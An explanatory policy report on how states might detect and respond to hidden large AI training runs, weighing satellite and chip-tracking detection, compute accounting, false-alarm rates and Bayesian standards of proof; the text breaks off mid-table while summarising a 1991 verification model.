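# Threatened Responses to Hidden AI Training Runs When Verification Can Err

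## What is threatened, and what makes the threat credible?

Developers *train* a modern AI system by running an enormous number of calculations over a body of data and adjusting the system's internal settings until it performs well. Larger training runs generally produce more capable systems, so some researchers propose that states cap the size of training runs or stop rivals from completing the most dangerous ones. Under either policy, states would have to deal with a government that trains in secret.

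A *hidden run* is a large training run that a state conceals from a rival or from inspectors, in breach of an agreement or the rival's declared red line. The *enforcer* is the state, coalition or treaty body that threatens to respond with sanctions, sabotage or force. Its evidence will rarely be conclusive. Monitoring can miss a real run or cast suspicion on an innocent state.

### What a large run needs, and why a state might hide one

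Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Specialized chips do this arithmetic, and their capacity is commonly measured in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

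A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's, would take roughly 25,000 H100 chips three months. One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If the run gets half of that in practice, it needs about 2.3 million chip-days. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the site would draw about 35 megawatts throughout.

A state that wants to conceal such a run must therefore hide the chips, the building, its power supply and the staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) singles out computing power for monitoring because frontier training requires it and hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Governments can also withhold chips from one another, which ties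 monitoring to enforcement.

A state might train AI in secret because of what it could gain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might give one state complete dominance over the rest. Fear is another motive, since a government that suspects its rival of training in secret has a reason to do the same, even if it would rather that both stopped. Secrecy also protects a large project when rivals have threatened to wreck any they find. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but that this may change as governments come to see what is at stake.

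### Threats without an agreement

Where no agreement limits training, a state that fears a rival's project can monitor it through its intelligence services and threaten to disrupt it. This threat is the basis of *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a regime proposed by Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer. Under MAIM, a state's rivals would respond to any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed itself.

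Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing toward superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival, because it could lose control of the system and endanger every other state, or keep control and gain power that its rivals may be unable to resist. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it is complete. They also have the means, from tampering by insiders to attacks on data centers. Defense is hard because, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate, a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. A government that follows this reasoning expects to lose its project, and so does not begin. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that MAIM is already the default condition between AI powers and that it requires only a shared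 recognition of the situation, not lengthy treaty negotiations.

The argument has a gap for hidden runs, because the saboteur has to know where the project is. The project that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss at most length is an American crash program in a desert compound, which satellites could easily observe, so nobody would need to infer its existence from doubtful signs. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examine the same kind of standoff under the name "Threat of Sabotage". They judge that it stays stable only while states can see well into one another's AI projects and can sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold as long as frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but Barnett and Scher do not count on that lasting. They add that an AI project must guard its systems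 tightly enough to keep them from terrorists and other non-state groups, but loosely enough that a rival government can look in and interfere.

### Threats under a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to admit inspectors, who can confirm that its data centers are harmless. A treaty makes such inspection mandatory. The parties agree on a limit, inspectors check that they keep to it, and the enforcer threatens to respond to a breach.

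Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have drafted such an agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and forbid anyone to gather more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. It would respond to a violator first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further. On the assumptions used above, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

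*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends Plan A to the same two governments. Under this plan, they declare their computing facilities, pause new training, and later resume it with their research open to each other. In the scenario, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Without a treaty, an enforcer is largely limited to detection methods that don't need the suspect state's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reviews ten ways to detect unauthorized training or data centers, and sorts them by what they require. Some need little or no access to the suspect country, while others work only if that country lets inspectors in or if states have already agreed on rules for advanced chips.

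No binding international limit on training runs was publicly known by early December 2026. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found that many initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* (2026) reported that this accord is also voluntary and carries no penalties. A former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investments noted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026) that the signers merely "believe" each company "should" adopt controls.

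Governments have gone no further in their dealings with each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September to open a dialogue. In November the two presidents reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included it. The understanding does not cover AI training.

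The proposals closest to a training limit came from industry. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would commit not to cross. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* (2026) noted that he gave neither a level nor a starting date. Eight days later, OpenAI made a similar proposal to other developers, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On December 2, Fauchet (2026) was still asking, in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, who would monitor compliance. For now, then, a threat against a hidden run would have to rest on a red line that one government declares on its own.

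### What deterrence requires

Deterrence uses the threat of a consequence to persuade a state not to act. The state has to know which actions would bring that consequence, so the threat needs a clear red line. A treaty can set the line at a specific amount of computing. MAIM's line is much vaguer. Hendrycks and colleagues direct the threat at "destabilizing" projects, and they list the definition of escalation thresholds among the open-ended problems that states have yet to work through. A numerical limit, however, goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, and an unchanged limit would permit it.

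The enforcer must also be able to detect a run, and the target must believe that the enforcer can. It is disputed whether rival governments can observe each other's projects this well. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, no credible mechanisms currently exist to verify claims about training runs, which makes treaties hard to sustain.

Detection is of little use without the ability to respond in time. The *response window* is the period between the start of a hidden run and the point when a response no longer helps. Sanctions that hurt only after the window closes may punish a violator, but they leave it with the finished system.

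The enforcer must also be willing to respond. It issues its threat beforehand, when doing so carries little risk. It has to carry the threat out after an alarm, when deterrence may already have failed and a response could bring retaliation, or humiliation if the alarm proves false. If the target can foresee that the enforcer would rather wait at that point, the threat will do little to deter it. A *credible threat* is one that the enforcer would prefer, or is bound, to carry out when the time comes.

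MAIM relies on states preferring to carry out their threats. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state whose survival is at stake will want to act, and that each side's readiness to do so must be common knowledge. This is persuasive for an enforcer that is sure of its facts. An enforcer that is unsure whether an alarm is real has a harder choice, because an attack carries its own risks and the danger it would avert may not exist. One remedy is to make the response less risky, as Plan A tries to do. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) explains that China would put its new data centers in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, so that if the deal collapsed, each side could move against the other's computing power without attacking the other's territory.

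A *commitment*, by contrast, is an arrangement that binds the enforcer to respond even if it would then prefer not to. For example, a treaty might say that sanctions begin automatically once inspectors report a breach, unless the members vote to stop them. Such a clause makes hesitation less likely, but it also applies when the inspectors are wrong.

Deterrence requires assurance as well as threats. A state must expect that the enforcer will leave it alone if it complies. If it expects punishment either way, complying means giving up the benefits of a hidden run and gaining nothing in return. To address this, Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that only run consumer services. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

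### Misses, false alarms and enforcement errors

An *alarm* is a monitoring result that the enforcer reads as a sign of a hidden run. The *detection probability*, *d*, is the chance of an alarm when there is a hidden run. The *false-alarm probability*, *a*, is the chance of an alarm when there is no hidden run. A *miss* is a hidden run that raises no alarm, and its probability is 1 − *d*.

The examples below use *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.05. These are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not measurements, and the real values could be very different.

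| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden run | Detection: *d* = 0.8 | Miss: 1 − *d* = 0.2 |
| No hidden run | False alarm: *a* = 0.05 | Correct silence: 1 − *a* = 0.95 |

With monitoring of this quality, an enforcer would on average detect 80 of every 100 hidden runs and wrongly suspect a state in 5 of every 100 cases without one. The two rates usually rise and fall together, because an enforcer that treats fainter signs as grounds for suspicion will catch more hidden runs but also suspect more innocent states. The probability that a suspected state is guilty depends on both rates and on how common hidden runs are.

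Mistakes can also happen after the alarm. An *enforcement error* is a response that fails to stop a real run, does unintended damage or hits the wrong target. A cyberattack on a training cluster might leave the run intact, or spread to a power grid that also serves a city. Because some responses fail, the enforcer will stop fewer hidden runs than it detects. Even a strike that goes exactly as planned is an enforcement error if the alarm was false.

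## How often would monitoring miss a hidden run or accuse an innocent state?

Nobody has measured either error rate. There is no binding limit to enforce, so inspectors have no confirmed violations to test their methods against. Researchers have studied misses indirectly, by estimating how large a site must be before outsiders would notice it and how many chips a government could hide. A literature search found no published false-alarm rate for hidden training runs.

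A state could train in secret at a site the enforcer doesn't know about, or it could misuse a data center it has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, treats these as separate problems. At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are and must establish how they have been used. For undeclared sites, inspectors must show that none exists anywhere in the country.

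### Undeclared sites

A large data center produces a lot of heat, and its cooling equipment is visible from above. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the research group Epoch AI describes how it looks for this equipment in satellite images, then estimates a site's capacity with the help of permits and hardware specifications. Smaller sites are harder to find this way.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that detection begins to fail when a site is as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although its building may cover only 2,000 square meters. A cooling tower on such a small building stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have one. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers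 as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits into a 12-meter container and has no distinctive appearance.

The figure of 10,000 rests on one analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers. In his test, the program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Clymer could also test it only on data centers he already knew about. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research can. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, they conclude that observers cannot rule out even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult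 to conceal.

Whether a threshold of 10,000 is good enough depends on the red line. The times below use the same assumptions about chip speed as before.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | How it looks from outside if nobody hides it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Clearly a data center | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | Usually recognizable | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
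| 1,000 | Much like other commercial buildings | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100 | No distinctive feature | 7.6 months | 63 years |

The chance that satellites detect a hidden run depends on where the red line is set. To exceed 10²⁶ FLOP quickly, a violator would need a site large enough that satellites would probably detect it, unless it was well hidden. But a site with 1,000 chips could exceed the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks, and satellites alone would probably miss it.

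An enforcer can also look for missing chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could count new chips at the factory and check that each one reaches a monitored site. Accounting for chips already sold would be harder.

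Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its data, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It had located the buildings that housed only 15%, though it was looking just for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is roughly 40 times the number of chips needed for a three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

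Other attempts at a count have had similar gaps. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that, according to Epoch AI, some U.S. data centers are too obscure to appear in the news or in any database, and many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. These gaps remain even though companies in the United States publish a good deal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the Chinese total as an unanswered question.

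Chip smuggling provides the closest evidence to a real miss rate. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers have a strong reason to hide their shipments. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. That is about 45% of the smuggled capacity if the median is right, 19% at the top of the range, and nearly all of it at the bottom. These shares of chips may understate detection, because an enforcer that finds part of a shipment may well suspect the rest, and American intelligence may know of cases that were never made public.

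The AI Futures Project expects a much better count under Plan A, where both governments would open their records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the project thinks the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because so many are in enormous data centers and manufacturers' sales records lead to many of the others. The project also estimates that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval, median near 0.5%) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that an equally competent Chinese effort to hold some back begins a year before the deal. Members of the project disagreed about these numbers while writing the plan and still regard them as very uncertain.

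Half a percent of the world's computing power is a large amount. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If that were the total when the deal began, 0.5% would be a million, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two days if all of them could work together. The AI Futures Project is less alarmed because it compares a secret project with its open rivals. About half of the 200 million would be doing AI research and development, so the secret project would have roughly a hundredth of its rivals' computing power and would advance slowly. This comparison is reassuring if the danger is that the secret project overtakes its rivals, but less so under a treaty that prohibits everyone from training above a fixed limit, because the open projects would not be advancing.

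The interval of 0.1% to 1.4% measures hardware and can't be converted into a value for *d*. It also allows for ambiguous evidence, on which an enforcer might already act. One of Plan A's authors estimates a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal in its first ten years, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act. That estimate is a personal judgment about a chain of events in which a state must decide to cheat, escape an effective response and then make rapid progress. He thinks it more likely, at about 50%, that the deal breaks down or badly degrades over the same period.

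### Forbidden use of declared sites

Inspectors at a declared data center can count the chips, but they also have to check that the owner is telling the truth about how it uses them. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for this, most of which would also help to uncover undeclared sites. Security features inside the chips could record what each chip does. Devices on the network cables could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure power consumption and other physical signs, which inspectors would check against the same declarations. The other three layers would draw on the many people who work in AI, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

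Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, but no full version exists yet. They expect that states could circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, although on-chip features might eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. This is a reason to fund the research, but we can't infer from it how likely monitoring is to detect a hidden run.

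Most of the technical layers rely on some form of *compute accounting*. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Suppose inspectors examine 90 days of activity at a site with 100,000 H100s, a total of 9 million chip-days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 2.3 million of them, or 26%, and would leave an obvious gap in the accounts. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 0.26%, so a 1% error in the inspectors' measurements could hide three runs of that size.

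Inspectors can check the register by repeating a random sample of the declared work. If they repeat a fraction *f* of the entries and *k* entries are false, they find at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With a sample of 1%, they have a 95% chance of exposing an operator that has falsified 300 entries, but only a 10% chance if it has falsified 10. Sampling therefore takes little computation and works well against a large deception, provided that each entry covers a small amount of work. It also requires computers that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Repeating a calculation shows only that the operator described its work truthfully, so inspectors must still decide whether the work was allowed.

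The scale of the violation also matters. Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about verification, but they analyze only violations that use thousands of chips for multiple months. On the assumptions above, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the limit in the MIRI treaty, so their optimism does not extend to runs just above that limit. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several medium-sized sites might share a single run, so inspectors may have to monitor sites that look too small to matter.

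### Where false alarms come from

Some permitted work resembles training. Running a trained model, which researchers call *inference*, uses the same chips as training it. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would struggle to tell training from inference by outside signs such as power consumption, at least when a government is trying to fool them. Temporary access to the code would make this easier. A cap on the data that can pass in and out of a small group of chips would also help, because chips in a large training run must exchange far more data than chips that only produce text.

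The boundary between training and inference is blurred. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces huge numbers of answers and developers adjust it according to how good the answers are, so much of the work is inference. Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1951, also shows that no general procedure can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether its behavior has some given property. Inspectors can restrict the programs that a site may run, or accept that they will sometimes be wrong.

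Lawful but undeclared sites are another source of error, because to an outside observer they look the same as clandestine ones. A site might be undeclared because an agreement exempts military computing or because a company missed a filing deadline. Many buildings that are not data centers also draw a lot of power at a constant rate. Koopmanschap and Barten mention telephone exchanges, cold stores, factories that run continuously and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, with capacities of up to 500 megawatts, which is 50 times what a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs.

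A monitoring system that rarely errs about any one site can still often accuse innocent governments, because it checks many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If an enforcer checks 500 innocent sites in a country, has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, and makes independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. To lower that chance to 5%, the enforcer would have to reduce the error rate for each site to about one in 10,000.

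In practice, an enforcer would investigate a flag before treating it as an alarm, and most investigations would probably find no violation. But an investigation may require a visit, which a government may refuse for security reasons. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. This presumption makes it harder for a guilty state to stall, but it also turns an innocent state's refusal into a false alarm.

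Bad records can raise suspicion even when no suspicious site exists. Chips fail and get thrown away, dealers resell them, and clerks mistype serial numbers. If a register of 20.2 million chips were wrong about 0.1% of them, about 20,000 would appear to be missing, enough to fill two sites of 10,000 each. An enforcer could not tell from the register alone whether those chips were in a secret data center or a scrapyard.

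Someone might also fabricate the evidence. A third country could profit from a quarrel between two others, and an informant who expects a reward has a reason to exaggerate. Intelligence is especially open to this problem because third parties find it hard to verify, as Baker and colleagues observe, so the other members of a treaty may have to take the accuser's word. Baker and colleagues also urge caution with monitoring tools that can be used for enforcement. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any action, so that one government could not both make an accusation and act on it.

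### When the weakest layer decides

An enforcer with several layers of verification must choose how many of them have to give a warning to trigger an alarm. Suppose three layers detect a hidden run with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and each gives a false warning 5% of the time. These numbers are again invented, and assume for now that the layers' errors are independent. A hidden run then escapes all three with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.012.

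| Warnings needed for an alarm | Detection probability (*d*) | False-alarm probability (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.988 | 0.143 |
| At least two | 0.824 | 0.007 |
| All three | 0.288 | 0.0001 |

How much the weakest layer contributes depends on how many warnings the enforcer requires. If one is enough, the two strongest layers alone would detect 98% of hidden runs, and adding the weakest raises detection by less than one percentage point while raising the false-alarm probability from 10% to 14%. If the enforcer requires two warnings, the weakest layer is well worth having, because it raises detection from 72% to 82% and the false-alarm probability by only half a percentage point.

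Assuming that the layers err independently is generous, because a secret kept by a handful of loyal people may defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence agencies together. If one hidden run in ten could evade every layer, no rule would raise *d* above 0.9. Innocent states can also trigger several layers at once. A lawful but secret military data center might show up in satellite images, power records and an informant's report, each accurate but incomplete. Their agreement would be good evidence that the site exists, but inspectors could still mistake its purpose in every layer. If 3% of innocent states had such a site and it always triggered all three layers, the false-alarm probability would be at least 3% even under the strictest rule, which is 240 times the value in the table.

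The weakest part of a regime does determine the outcome when a violator can choose which part to face. Suppose the three numbers are now the enforcer's chances of detecting three different routes to a hidden run, with 0.9 for misusing a declared data center, 0.8 for diverting new chips, and 0.4 for stocking a secret site with old ones. A state that knows these chances will take the last route, so *d* is 0.4, and raising 0.9 to 0.99 would not change *d*. A state that didn't know which route was safest and picked one at random would face an average chance of 0.7, so the enforcer gains something by keeping its weak points secret.

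Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion without assigning probabilities. They divide the enforcer's work into controlling monitored facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden capacity. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as forbidden runs come to need less computing power, and they argue that this search determines whether verification succeeds. They don't conclude that all research money should go to it, since progress on the other two tasks may be easier. Better tracking of new chips would also keep the stock of hidden ones from growing.

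### Can rivals observe each other's progress?

Without a treaty, the enforcer loses most of these layers and has to rely on satellites, sales records and spies. In 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that AI progress is too hard to observe for the kind of deterrence MAIM proposes. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended MAIM in a reply.

The gap between what a rival needs to see and what it can observe favors Arnold's side. MAIM's threat applies to projects close to a dangerous level of ability, but outsiders mostly see what goes into a project, such as chips, buildings and electricity. The relation between these inputs and the resulting system keeps changing. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency cited earlier, two data centers that look identical from orbit could differ threefold in what they can achieve because one uses methods a year ahead of the other's. According to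 404 Media, Epoch AI has conceded that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much.

A defender of MAIM can answer that governments have never relied on satellites alone, and that the insiders and hackers MAIM counts on for sabotage could also report on what a project is doing. This answer is fairly strong for today's large developers, which employ many people. It is weaker for a small team that a government has recruited for its discretion. The access also may not last, because the more seriously a government takes the threat of sabotage, the harder it will work to keep intruders out, and its rival will then lose the information it needs to make a measured threat.

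Some researchers want to monitor AI research as well as hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that states are complying with limits on research, with a separate group for those meant to expose or prevent covert projects. It informally assesses the methods' costs and benefits and ranks them, which gives an enforcer an order in which to try them, but it doesn't give error rates.

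A rival can probably detect a very large data center unless its owner has gone to great lengths to hide it. But nobody has shown that the rival could reliably tell from outside whether the data center is training a model or serving customers, or how close its owner is to superintelligence. An enforcer is therefore more likely to misjudge a big project it has found than to overlook one.

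## How sure must an enforcer be before it responds?

An enforcer that receives an alarm has to estimate how likely it is that the suspected state is guilty. The estimate depends on the two error rates and on the *prior*, *q*, which is the probability that the enforcer gave to a hidden run before the alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the three:

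probability of guilt after an alarm = *qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*a*)

With a prior of 5%, and *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.05 as before, 10,000 cases would include 500 hidden runs, 400 of which would raise an alarm. The other 9,500 cases would have no hidden run, but 475 of them would also raise an alarm. Only 400 of the 875 alarms would be real, so the probability of guilt after an alarm is 46%. The monitoring rarely raises an alarm about an innocent state, but innocent states are so common that most alarms are false.

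A second, independent system would raise an alarm in 320 of the 400 guilty cases and in about 24 of the 475 innocent ones, so a second alarm would raise the probability of guilt to 93%. If the second system raised no alarm, the probability would drop to 15%.

Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of guilt by *d*/*a*, which is 16 here. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, measures the strength of the evidence by this ratio. He criticizes the American habit of rating verification by detection probability alone, because a government could score 100% by declaring a violation every time. The false-alarm probability matters just as much. If *a* were really 0.10, two alarms would leave the probability of guilt at 77%.

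The prior matters too:

| Prior | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% |

Two governments can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about guilt, without either being irrational. O'Neill makes this point about the American dispute of the 1980s over whether the Soviet Union was keeping to its arms treaties. Hidden runs have no track record from which to calculate a prior, so each government has to estimate one by judging the suspect's motives and resources. If Scher and colleagues are right that large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, the prior should be low today. The prior also depends on how well the threat deters, but for now we can take the prior as given.

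### Two agencies with one informant

The probability of guilt rises from 46% to 93% only if the second alarm is independent of the first. Suppose two intelligence agencies report the same secret data center, but both heard about it from one engineer. If he made it up, both agencies are wrong, so the second report leaves the probability of guilt at 46%.

The enforcer often won't know whether its sources overlap, since agencies protect their informants' identities even from allies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the second agency is repeating the first. The second agency would then report a hidden run with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 if the first report was right, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 if it was wrong. The odds of guilt rise by a factor of 5.7 instead of 16, and the probability of guilt reaches only 83%. With a 50% chance of repetition, the probability of guilt reaches 59%.

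Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states arrange their verification methods into independent systems, so that there are several ways to detect a violation. This should help most when the systems rely on different kinds of evidence. A power meter and an informant are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, whereas two informants from the same office might be.

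### The threshold for acting

How high the probability of guilt must be depends on what the enforcer stands to gain and lose. Let *B* be the benefit of responding to a real hidden run, compared with doing nothing. Let *H* be the harm of responding against an innocent state, again compared with doing nothing. If the probability of guilt is *p*, responding is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average. This is positive when

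*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If an enforcer considers a wrongful response nine times as bad as a successful one is good (*H* = 9*B*), it must be at least 90% sure of a hidden run before it responds. It needs two independent alarms to be that sure. If it always waits for both, it will respond to 64% of hidden runs instead of 80%, and to 0.25% of innocent cases instead of 5%.

With the same numbers, this enforcer does best to check again and respond only if the second check confirms the alarm, provided that the result arrives before the response window closes. It would gain 0.12*B* on average this way, whereas it would lose 4.4*B* on average by responding straight after the first alarm. Doing nothing would bring no gain or loss.

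Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, which implies a very large *B* and so a low threshold. Taken alone, this argument could justify attacking without any alarm, because the threshold would fall below the 5% prior if *B* were more than 19 times *H*. But the argument omits that *H* can also be enormous, since an attack on an innocent nuclear power could start a war that the enforcer would not survive. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*, so knowing that both are large does not determine how much proof an enforcer needs.

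### How the planned response sets the standard of proof

The ratio depends on the response. Requesting an inspection does little harm to an innocent state, while a missile strike may kill people and provoke retaliation. The table below uses invented ratios and a prior of 5%.

| Response | *H*/*B* | Probability of guilt needed | Independent alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request an inspection | 0.1 | 9% | One |
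| Suspend chip exports | 0.5 | 33% | One |
| Sabotage the data center | 4 | 80% | Two |
| Launch a missile strike | 19 | 95% | Three |

An enforcer can therefore begin with mild measures and save the destructive ones until it has more evidence. But a mild response has a low threshold only if it does some good. If a violator would ignore an export suspension, *B* is close to zero and no amount of evidence would make the suspension worthwhile. An unreliable response also requires more evidence. For the enforcer with a 90% threshold, a response that stopped only half of the real runs it was aimed at would halve *B* and raise the threshold to 95%, so two alarms would no longer be enough.

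Top US officials doubt that any AI agreement could be credibly enforced or verified, according to the L.A. Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Whether they are right depends partly on the response they have in mind, because monitoring too weak to justify a strike may be good enough to justify sanctions. Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. The parties to the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles achieved rather high certainty, but they needed years of negotiation and a tight focus on one kind of activity. Harack and colleagues think states could adjust the certainty an AI agreement provides quite finely, because there are many tools for monitoring hardware and states can use each more or less intensively. They expect much less certainty from agreements that rely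 on monitoring people.

Some enforcement can happen before anyone has to judge guilt. Harack and colleagues describe chips that need a license to run certain computations. If inspectors wrongly withheld a license, an innocent operator would lose time, a far smaller *H* than that of a wrongful strike. Inspectors could therefore refuse a license on much weaker evidence than a strike would require. Licensing would not stop a run on older chips that lack the feature and that a state had hidden.

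The standard of proof also affects how much a violator can hide. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates how much computing power China could hide, but the estimate covers only diversion that leaves no unambiguous evidence. If the United States were prepared to demand inspections or halt chip deliveries on ambiguous evidence, China could probably divert less without triggering a response. Innocent discrepancies would also trigger responses more often.

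### Why better monitoring can leave more doubt

In the 1980s American officials wanted treaties whose monitoring would seldom leave them unsure. Eugene Rostow, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, promised in 1981 to keep ambiguous situations to a minimum. O'Neill argues that this was the wrong goal. When a state learns that its rival's monitoring has improved, it becomes less likely to cheat. The rival knows this, so it has more reason to think that an alarm is false. An alarm from the better system is stronger evidence of cheating, but the rival thought cheating less likely before the alarm.

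O'Neill shows this with a model of two governments, an observer and a suspect. The suspect knows how much it would gain by cheating without being accused, but the observer knows only that the gain is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. A suspect that cheats and is accused loses 1, and one that complies gets 0 whether or not it is accused. The observer gets 1 if the suspect complies and is not accused, 0 if it accuses the suspect, and −1 if the suspect cheats and is not accused. *B* and *H* are therefore both 1, so the observer should accuse when guilt is more likely than innocence.

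The observer relies on a test that returns either "guilty" or "innocent". For each of two tests, O'Neill works out the equilibrium, the pair of strategies where neither government would gain by changing only its own.

| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "guilty" reading if the suspect cheats | 30% | 76% |
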